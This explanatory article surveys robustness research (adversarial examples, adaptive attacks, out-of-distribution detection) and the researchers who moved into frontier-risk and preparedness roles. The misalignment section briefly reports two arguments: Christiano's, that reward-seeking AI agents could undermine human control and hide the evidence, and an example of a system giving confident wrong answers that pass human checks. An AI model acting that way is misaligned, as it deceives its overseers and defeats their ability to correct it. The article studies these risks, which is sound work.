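# Robustness researchers who moved into frontier-risk and preparedness roles

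## What do robustness researchers study, and what do frontier-risk roles involve?

Robustness research is the branch of machine learning that studies how AI models fail when their inputs change. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Another large part concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. People in frontier-risk roles measure, govern or try to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, from the most capable AI models. Several well-known robustness researchers later took such roles, including Aleksander Mądry (often spelled Madry), Zico Kolter, Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Whether their robustness work led them to worry about catastrophe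 depends on their histories and on how closely the two kinds of work are related, which is less than the shared word "safety" suggests.

### Adversarial examples

A linear classifier can show how an adversarial example works. This one labels grey pictures of handwritten digits, 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with each pixel's brightness a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by that pixel's weight, adds up the 10,000 products, and outputs "3" if the total is above zero and "7" if it is below. In this example, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a certain picture of a 7 scores −1. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Few people would notice the change, but each pixel now adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score. Across 10,000 pixels, that raises the score by 2, from −1 to +1, so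 the classifier outputs "3".

The score moves this much only because the signs of the changes match those of the weights. If the same 10,000 changes had random signs, most would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. So a model can withstand random noise of this size and still fail against someone who knows the weights.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule that the score moves by εmn, where ε is the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A picture with more pixels therefore allows a larger total change in the score, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25, a visible change that left the digits readable to a person, raised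 the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are not linear, so for them Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weight with the gradient, the rate at which the model's error rises as a given pixel gets brighter. One step in the direction of the gradient's sign made a wide variety of models misclassify. They took this as evidence that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear ones. The attack works, but that explanation has not held up well as a full account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial images tend to lie many linear pieces of the network away from the originals, which contradicts the assumption that both lie in a single linear region.

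The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers on the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one min-max objective. It is easier to read in two parts, with $W$ for the worst loss that an attacker can cause on one input:

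$$W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,W(\theta,x,y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs come from. The model's parameters are $\theta$. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, chosen from a set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$, such as all those that move no pixel by more than ε. $L$ is the loss, which is higher when the model's predictions are worse. In the first line, the attacker picks the allowed change that maximizes the loss for each input. In the second, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of this worst-case loss over the data, and training adjusts the parameters to make that average as small as possible.

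Nobody can solve the attacker's part exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking many small steps that increase the loss and pulling the input back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step left it. Their best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46%.

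That was a large advance for a researcher who started from zero, but an attacker would see it differently. Carlini, who has broken more published defences of image classifiers than perhaps anyone, said in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that 70% accuracy under attack means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is 76%. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, call the small-change problem a "toy" problem in *Position* (2025) and judge it largely unsolved after a decade of effort.

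### Threat models and adaptive attacks

A claim that a model is robust means little without a statement of what it is robust against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) asked anyone designing a defence to provide a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The set $\mathcal{S}$ describes only what the attacker can do. For a spam filter, the threat model might be that the attacker wants one advertisement to reach inboxes, can send test messages but cannot see the filter's parameters, and may reword the text as long as a customer can still read it.

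Robustness researchers normally assume that the attacker knows fully how the defence works. They took this rule from cryptography, where a designer may keep a key secret but should assume that the method will leak. A threat model also shouldn't assume that the attacker will give up if an attack is slow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of a defence that takes ten seconds to attack, which is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second.

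An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Researchers need such attacks because they have repeatedly mistaken weak defences for strong ones. Many defences scramble the gradient that standard attacks follow, so those attacks fail even though the inputs that cause errors still exist. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can estimate the gradient by querying the model, or follow a different loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, got past every defence they examined in a group of recently published ones, though the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. They concluded that such testing can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

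### Distribution shift and unfamiliar inputs

A model can also fail without an attacker. A system trained on scans from one hospital's machines may do badly on another's, and may give no sign of it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tried to detect such cases. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection", which means recognising that an input is unlike the training data and that people therefore shouldn't trust the model's answer to it.

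Their method uses the probability a classifier gives its top class, which most classifiers already produce. A low top probability is treated as a sign of an unfamiliar input. For example, a network with three classes gives each class a raw score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e, about 2.72, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top class gets 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%. Scores of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 give the top class only 51%. With a cutoff at 80%, the 94% answer passes and the 51% answer goes to a person to check.

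Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often a classifier gives a higher top probability to a familiar input than to an unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 50%. A classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs scored 95% against photographs of 397 kinds of scene, and a digit classifier scored 85% against printed characters. The method came close to guessing when the unfamiliar inputs were only mildly different. A program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech scored 61% on blog posts.

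The main weakness is that strange inputs can get confident answers. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so scores of 1, −2 and −3 yield the same 94% as 4, 1 and 0, although all three are lower. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average top probability was 91%. Anyone who read that as the chance of being right would have been badly misled. They could still sort noise from digits fairly well, because real digits mostly scored even higher, and the 2021 survey still rated this simple method as hard to beat.

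### Frontier-risk roles

Frontier-risk jobs differ mainly in what their holders can decide. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's name for tracking dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards that each capability level requires. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the team's task was to work out whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them.

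*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does similar work. Staff write down concrete ways someone could use a model to do severe harm, and build test tasks that stand in for the abilities required. They set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to apply stated safeguards. Then they run the tests, and if the model crosses the threshold, they add the safeguards and have a separate team try to get around them. A low score is informative only if the testers tried hard to draw out the most the model can do, a practice called capability elicitation.

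Such a team can decide how to test and what to recommend, but the company's leadership decides whether to release a model and controls the team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI told Constantin that it had not disbanded the team, and that leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, responsibility is split by subject.

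A board safety committee sits above management. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, and *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes its work as overseeing risk management. Committee members do not run the tests themselves, but of all the roles described here, theirs comes closest to having the power to block a release.

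Government institutes have less of that power than their names suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Other governments can weaken that goodwill. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute unreleased models, then reversed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed statutory access to models and a power to stop among the gaps in British regulation.

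The American counterpart is even weaker. Its budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British one, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House's framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. Officials finished it in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

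Independent evaluators work by agreement with the companies they assess. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people on site for four months, with limited access and a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. An evaluator can decide what to conclude and, within the agreement, what to publish, but the company decides whether to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry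 little weight in developers' decisions. A safety nonprofit without such access can do research and argue in public, but has no formal say in those decisions.

### Misuse, misalignment and the distance between the fields

People in these roles worry about two routes to catastrophe, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when people use a working AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking a power grid. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, which makes the system, rather than its user, the adversary. Shah and colleagues' example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has information showing they are wrong.

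Christiano's statement is about misalignment. Christiano argues that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and describes these numbers as a way of stating a subjective belief.

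Work to prevent misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to cause serious harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and they name robustness among the remedies.

So there is a connection between the fields, but it is partial. The attacker in the adversarial-examples literature is a person, which puts that work closest to misuse. Failures under distribution shift mostly belong to a further category in Shah and colleagues' scheme, mistakes, where the AI system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan, on the ground that ordinary testing can greatly reduce them and that they are much less likely than misuse or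 misalignment to cause severe harm. (They do expect robust training and estimates of a model's uncertainty to help against misalignment.)

Connecting either subject to catastrophe requires a further belief that AI systems will become capable enough for a failure or an attack to kill a great many people. The min-max objective does not imply this. Its loss $L$ can measure any kind of error, and in 2017 it usually measured misread digits.

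A researcher could therefore spend a whole career on robustness without any view on catastrophe, as the field's stated reasons for its work show. Mądry and colleagues cited self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues listed three common motives: to stop real attackers, such as spammers; to learn a system's worst case; and to measure how far machine perception falls short of human perception. Random testing is a poor way to find the worst case, since a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Regulation has since added another motive, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cites the European AI Act's robustness requirements for high-risk systems. As late as March 2023, Mądry's witness biography for the US Congress described a research programme about "robustness and deployability". Carlini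 explained that he broke so many defences simply because he enjoyed it. Hendrycks and Gimpel did write in 2016 that detecting errors was of great concern to AI safety, but they also gave the example of a medical model that should have passed a hard case to a doctor, and a reader interested only in that kind of use had reason enough to adopt the method.

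## Who made the move, and how small a minority are they?

How many people moved from robustness to catastrophic risk depends on what counts as moving. Many robustness researchers have signed an open letter about AI, but a list of them would reveal little about careers. A shorter list includes only people who became known in large part for work on adversarial examples, distribution shift or OOD detection, and who later took a post focused mainly on catastrophic or frontier risk. People who have since left such a post still count, because the question is why they took it.

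Eight well-known people pass both tests. A date in brackets in the fourth column is the latest date for which there is good evidence that the person held the post.

| Person | Earlier work | Frontier-risk role | Position in late 2026, or last confirmed | Leader or researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Adversarial training (2017) | Head of preparedness at OpenAI, October 2023 to mid-2024 | Back at OpenAI, working on model safety (November 2026) | Led a team |
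| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Distribution shift (2009) | Head of preparedness at OpenAI, July 2024 to spring 2025 | Head of recruiting at OpenAI (December 2025) | Led a team |
| Zico Kolter | Provable robustness (2017) | OpenAI board member since August 2024, chair of its safety committee | Same (September 2026) | Leads a board committee |
| Dan Hendrycks | OOD detection (2016), corrupted images (2019) | Director of the Center for AI Safety, since 2022 | Same (2025) | Leads an organisation |
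| Jacob Steinhardt | Provable robustness (2018) | Co-founder and head of Transluce, since 2024 | Same (2025) | Leads an organisation |
| Adam Gleave | Attacks on game-playing agents (2019) | Co-founder and head of FAR.AI, since 2022 | Same (2025) | Leads an organisation |
| David Krueger | OOD generalisation (2020) | Adviser to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023; founder of Evitable, 2025 | Evitable (2025) | Leads an organisation |
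| Nicholas Carlini | Breaking published defences (from 2016) | Researcher at Anthropic, since March 2025 | Same (early 2026) | Research post |

The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI are nonprofits that research AI risk, and Transluce is the nonprofit evaluator now examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Evitable is a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI.

### What the eight had worked on

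Their earlier work was more varied than the word "robustness" suggests. Kolter and Steinhardt looked for proofs that small changes to an input couldn't alter a network's answer. Unlike adversarial training, a proof covers every allowed attack, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof is short for the linear digit classifier described earlier, with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.02. A change of ε per pixel moves the score by at most 200ε, so a picture of a 7 that scores −1 is safe against every change smaller than 0.005 per pixel. A deep network has no such simple formula. Kolter and Eric Wong in 2017, and Steinhardt with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang in 2018, computed an outer limit on how far an allowed change could push the network's output. If the right answer still scores highest at that limit, no attack of that size can succeed. The limit is often loose, so a network may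 be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

Gleave and colleagues attacked models without altering any pixels. In simulated two-player sports, they trained an opponent to beat one particular victim, and it won by flailing or lying on the ground in ways that confused the victim, without learning to play well. Krueger worked on models that must cope with places not covered by their training data. One method trains on data from several sources and penalises differences in error between them. With a strong enough penalty, a model with 10% errors at each of two hospitals scores better than one with 5% at the first and 14% at the second. The second model has the lower average error, but its unevenness suggests that it relies on something peculiar to the first hospital. After the OOD detection paper with Kevin Gimpel, Hendrycks worked with Thomas Dietterich on a test that degrades photographs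 with effects such as noise, blur and fog, and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Hendrycks's homepage lists the OOD baseline and the distribution shift benchmarks among his main contributions, alongside his directorship of the Center for AI Safety.

### Three doubtful passes

Quiñonero Candela has the weakest reputation of the group as a robustness researcher. He co-edited *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a standard book on the subject, but many people in the field knew him better for running applied machine learning at Facebook. He also led OpenAI's preparedness team only briefly. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that he took over the team in July and later announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. According to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier*, he spent three months writing code and then became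 head of recruiting. By late 2025 he had no frontier-risk role, so a count of only current posts would exclude him.

Kolter's OpenAI role is a second job. Kolter's own biography starts with a professorship and the headship of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, then lists the OpenAI board seat and posts at the security company Gray Swan AI and at Bosch. But the work on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is about frontier risk. When Kolter joined, Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* described the committee as making recommendations on critical safety decisions. Two years later, a user-submitted item on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), still named Kolter as the committee's leader and said it had the final say over new models. The item is weak evidence for that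 power, but it agrees with what OpenAI said in 2024 about delaying releases.

Carlini passes the role test only on a generous reading. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, wrote that he would join Anthropic for a year "to continue my research on adversarial machine learning", so he changed employer more than subject. He also wrote that he would work on safety and security there, and that he wanted to influence the design of frontier models before their release. Anthropic described him in February 2026 as a researcher on its Safeguards team, which works to prevent misuse. He leads no organisation. He had considered starting a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, but chose Anthropic instead.

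Mądry clearly passes, having entered frontier-risk work twice since 2023, with other work in between. OpenAI reassigned him in mid-2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, another OpenAI executive, then oversaw preparedness. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, repeating a story in The Verge, reports that he moved to work on AI reasoning and then left for a venture on the economic effects of AI. On November 1, 2026, Money.pl's *Polak wraca do giganta AI. "To czas daleko idącej ostrożności"* (2026) announced that he was returning to OpenAI to work on the dangers of AI with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week later, Wirtualna Polska's *Prof. Mądry o sztucznej inteligencji. "Żarty się skończyły"* (2026) described him as already back.

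### A count from ten landmark papers

Nobody keeps a register of robustness researchers, so any estimate of the movers' share needs a stand-in for the field. The authors of ten landmark papers will do for a rough one. Four of the papers have come up already: those by Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), and Mądry and colleagues (2017), and *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner. Three more are the two papers on provable robustness and the one by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019). The remaining three are:

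- *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and six colleagues, which introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed them in deep networks
- Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper on stronger attacks, which broke a defence that had looked nearly perfect
- a 2017 paper by Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant, which improved on Hendrycks and Gimpel's way of spotting unfamiliar inputs

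The ten author lists contain 32 names. Szegedy, Goodfellow, Carlini, Wagner and Hendrycks each appear twice, which leaves 27 people. Five of them (19%) pass both tests: Mądry, Kolter, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Carlini. (Gleave, Krueger and Quiñonero Candela wrote none of the ten papers.) One more or one fewer person passing would change the share by nearly four percentage points.

Most of the other 22 did what successful researchers usually do. By their last known posts, mostly as of 2025, twelve were at universities or public research institutes:

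- Joan Bruna at New York University
- Wagner at Berkeley
- Gimpel at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago
- Ludwig Schmidt and Percy Liang at Stanford
- Adrian Vladu at the French national research centre, CNRS
- Wong at the University of Pennsylvania
- Shiyu Liang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University
- Li at Wisconsin
- Srikant at Illinois
- Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon
- Dietterich, emeritus, at Oregon State

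Some of them still work on robustness, so staying put often meant staying with the subject.

Eight were at companies. Goodfellow, Dumitru Erhan and Jonathon Shlens were at Google DeepMind, and Rob Fergus led Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Szegedy had founded a company that automates mathematics, and Athalye had co-founded one that finds errors in data. Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksandar Makelov, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Mądry, had followed him to OpenAI. The other two, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, are harder to classify.

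The 19% is probably too high, because the list favours papers whose authors are already known to have moved. Seven of the ten papers have at least one of the five movers as an author. The other three have eleven authors between them, none of whom passes both tests. The list could also have included other famous papers, such as Battista Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper on evading classifiers, the 2015 paper on an attack called DeepFool, and a 2018 paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues on detecting unfamiliar inputs. These three would add 15 authors, none known for a frontier-risk role, and lower the share to 5 in 42, or 12%.

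### Borderline cases

Sutskever co-wrote the 2013 paper, and few people have done more to make the dangers of advanced AI a public subject. But he is best known for making neural networks work, especially the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, so he fails the reputation test. His later role fits better. In July 2023 he became co-leader of a new OpenAI team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He left in May 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence the next month, as Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) recounts. The company aims to build superintelligence as well as make it safe, so whether his later work counts as a move into frontier risk is a matter of judgement.

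As early as January 2016, in an email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever discussed the possibility that an unscrupulous developer could build an unsafe AI system whose abilities then grew very fast. He argued that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. The adversarial-examples paper came about two years earlier and could have influenced his concern, but the email is about secrecy and the speed of progress, and adversarial examples play no part in its argument.

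Zaremba, also an author of the 2013 paper, is a co-founder of OpenAI, according to Science in Poland. For most of the years after 2013, he was better known for work on robotics and code generation. But in January 2025 he was first author of an OpenAI paper on whether models resist attacks better when they spend longer reasoning, and in March 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit foundation named him head of "AI resilience", a brief that includes biological threats. He may now be a better case than Carlini on the role test. It is much less clear when Zaremba became worried about catastrophe than when Sutskever did. Co-founding OpenAI in 2015 shows an interest in very capable AI, and some of the founders were worried about it, but that doesn't show whether Zaremba was.

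Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in creating modern deep learning, made OOD generalisation a main theme of his research around 2019. He argued that models would have to learn causes to cope with changed conditions. He now directs research at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design. That job easily passes the role test, but he took up OOD generalisation late in his career, when he was already famous for other work. Bengio has written that he had known of the arguments about catastrophe for years without taking them to heart, and that he changed his mind in early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. By then he had been working on OOD generalisation for several years. He credits the change to what the new models could do, so by his own account, AI progress caused his concern.

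Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, is known for measuring uncertainty in neural networks. His best-known method, devised with Zoubin Ghahramani, runs the same input through a network many times, each time with a different random part switched off. The network is relatively sure if the answers agree, but a person should check if they vary widely. This work is closely related to OOD detection, and whether it passes the reputation test depends on how broadly one defines the field. In September 2023 the British government made Gal research director of its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute two months later. Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis has a passage on "AI safety", but its examples are things like medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Gal made no well-known statement between the thesis and the taskforce that would date a concern about catastrophe.

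Nicolas Papernot is well established in robustness, but it is less clear whether he has moved into frontier-risk work. He made his name with early attacks on image classifiers and a software library for testing models against them, and he co-developed the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016. In 2025 he and the legal scholar Catherine Régis became co-directors of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. The programme funds work on a broad range of harms, including misinformation, so it is not chiefly about catastrophe. Papernot came to it from computer security, and his public record does not show when, or whether, he became worried about catastrophe.

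Makelov's case suggests that less famous people may have moved too. He co-wrote a landmark robustness paper with Mądry, though one paper hardly makes robustness a main part of his reputation. He then took up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, and in 2025 co-wrote an OpenAI paper on why models trained on a narrow kind of bad advice can start to misbehave broadly. His later work is at least as close to misalignment as Carlini's is.

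### How the share changes

| Who counts as having moved | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests, leaders only (without Carlini) | 4 of 27 | 15% |
| Both tests | 5 of 27 | 19% |
| Also Sutskever and Zaremba | 7 of 27 | 26% |
| Also Makelov | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Also Gal and Papernot, with their co-authors | 10 of 35 | 29% |
| Both tests, with the three extra papers | 5 of 42 | 12% |

Gal and Papernot wrote none of the ten papers, so counting them as movers without adding their coauthors to the total would inflate the share who moved. Including one well-known paper by each adds eight people, two of whom moved, and barely changes the share. Bengio has no comparable single paper on OOD generalisation, so he is not in the table.

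Even on the most generous count, about seven in ten of these authors did not make the move. These authors are also the field's most prominent members, the people companies and funders would approach first. The whole field is far larger. Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples has thousands of entries. If those papers had only 2,000 authors between them, the eight people in the first table would make up 0.4%. That figure understates the share who moved, because it leaves out the junior researchers who went from robustness doctorates to safety teams, whom nobody has counted.

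Saachi Jain belongs to that younger group. She says she took her doctorate at MIT under Mądry, studying how networks represent data and what biases result, and then led the OpenAI team that trains models to be safe. In August 2026, OpenAI told Constantin that she was its head of safety. She now oversees much of the work that Mądry once led, but she isn't in the table because she wasn't known for robustness research before she started working on safety.

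Frontier-risk employers also hire from outside robustness research. In February 2026, OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as its new head of preparedness. According to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026), he had previously worked on synthetic training data as a product manager at Google DeepMind, and had also worked at Palantir and Unity. None of this was robustness research. A background in the field may have helped Mądry and Quiñonero Candela get the job, but OpenAI did not require it.

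The eight cases are also not independent. Steinhardt was one of Hendrycks's two doctoral advisers at Berkeley. Carlini and Mądry wrote about adaptive attacks together in 2020, and Carlini and Kolter worked together in 2023 on automated ways of getting past language models' safeguards. People who share students, papers and conferences also share arguments and job offers, so if several turned to catastrophic risk within a few years, some may have followed the others.

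## How could one tell whether robustness work caused the concern?

If robustness work caused someone's concern about catastrophe, they would have worried less, or later, had they spent those years on speech recognition instead. That alternative can't be observed, so the available evidence is the order of events, the reasons people gave, and comparisons with people who did other work.

Concern here also means thinking catastrophe likely enough, and near enough, to affect what one should work on, not just having heard the argument. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI systems, and still feeling good about his own research, partly because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. Dating his concern from that reading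 would place it about four years too early.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

The concern may have come first. A student who already feared catastrophe might choose robustness as the nearest respectable topic. If so, there should be some sign of the worry from before the first robustness paper, and some statement linking it to the choice of topic. Evidence of early worry alone is not enough, because a worried student may take up robustness only because a supervisor suggested it.

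Robustness results may have produced the concern. A researcher who watches one defence after another fail on small photographs might conclude that nobody will be able to secure a far more capable system. That researcher should show no worry at the start, become worried while doing the work, and point to particular results as the reason. If the effect is general, robustness researchers should also worry more than equally prominent colleagues in other branches of machine learning, and some should have been worried well before ChatGPT.

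If rapid AI progress produced the concern, and robustness work only supplied useful skills, many researchers should change their minds soon after impressive new models appear, including people who never worked on robustness. Bengio roughly fits this pattern. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, his estimate of the time to human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. However, he is an imperfect comparison because he had worked on OOD generalisation.

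A funder or employer may also have drawn the person into frontier-risk work. If so, the offer should come before any sign of concern, which may appear only after the person starts the job, or never. Dates can mislead, though, because an employer who wants worried people will look for them. Someone who took the job before making any public statement of concern may still have discussed the risks privately beforehand.

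All four can be true of one person, and their effects may multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher puts the chance of extremely capable AI within 20 years at 5%, and the chance that its safeguards would then fail disastrously at 10%. That makes the chance of catastrophe 0.5%. After years of seeing defences broken, the researcher raises the estimated chance of failure to 40%, which brings the chance of catastrophe to 2%. New models then lead the researcher to raise the estimated chance of extremely capable AI to 50%, which brings the chance of catastrophe to 20%. Such a person would probably speak up just after the new models appeared. Anyone going by dates alone would attribute the concern to AI progress, although without the robustness work the chance of catastrophe would have reached only 5%.

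Robustness work can also change a career without changing any beliefs. It may lead to a job offer, since a company that wants people to attack its safeguards will look for someone with practice. It may also shape how the person does the job, if they keep habits such as writing out a threat model. These effects need different evidence from the concern itself. Evidence about the offer includes what the employer said at the time and who else got the same post. Evidence about the work comes from comparing the methods a person uses in the job with those in their earlier papers. Someone might well become worried because of ChatGPT, be hired for their robustness skills, and then be assigned biology tests that use little from robustness research.

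### Which evidence deserves the most weight

The best evidence about a researcher's concern is a statement made before the robustness work, because later events and employers cannot have influenced it. Such statements are rare, and their dates need to be verified. The owner of a personal homepage may have since rewritten its text, so an archived copy is better than the live page.

Statements from the time of the move are the next best evidence. They show what the person was willing to say then, but not when the belief began, and a new job gives people a reason to sound committed to its purpose. Later recollections are weaker evidence, even though they are more plentiful and detailed.

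Other people's accounts are the weakest evidence, unless they rest on documents. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told the BBC or anyone else that. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, but in his own account he first looked for the model's failures, and his worry grew over the following winter and spring.

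David Krueger's *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir in instalments, shows why the order of events matters. Krueger remembers telling fellow students over drinks that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", but admits to not remembering the conversation very well. The same instalment reproduces an email Krueger sent to Bengio's research group around 2015, siding with the "alarmists" and calling for a radical refocusing of research. The email is much better evidence of what Krueger believed at the time. Krueger also wrote that Russell began warning about AI after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but corrected this in the second part because Russell had spoken about the issue on a panel in 2013. A one-year mistake like this is easy to make, and in a researcher's own history it could make an effect appear to be the cause.

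### How people misremember their old opinions

People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were. Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023), in *From Primary to Presidency*, asked 602 Americans in May 2016 to rate presidential candidates from 0 to 100. Around the start of November, 414 of them rated the candidates again and tried to reproduce their May ratings. Democrats who had not backed Hillary Clinton in the primary had given her an average of 42 in May. The second time, they gave her 51 and remembered giving her 47. Across all candidates, people's remembered ratings followed their present ratings (standardised weight 0.58) more closely than their actual May ratings (0.37).

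The people most confident in their memories relied more on their present opinions, so confidence was not a sign of accuracy. In a third survey, Grady and colleagues explained the bias to respondents and asked whether it might have affected their own answers. Only 24% said it might have.

For *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased* (2023), Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues went back in late 2022 to 1,644 Germans who had answered questions about the pandemic in 2020 or early 2021. Vaccinated people remembered rating their chance of infection at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, but they had rated it at 3.68. The more strongly they identified with being vaccinated, the higher the risk they remembered, while unvaccinated people who identified strongly with their status remembered a lower one. This is a reason for caution about the recollections of people whose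 careers have come to depend on a belief. In follow-up experiments, neither a warning about the bias nor a small reward for accuracy clearly helped. The chance of a 25-euro bonus reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Neither study involved scientists recalling their professional views, and careers in robustness go back further than two years. Older research on voters covers longer gaps. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) reports that Niemi, Katz and Newman followed a national panel of Americans from 1972 to 1976. Of those who changed their party allegiance, 91% said they had not.

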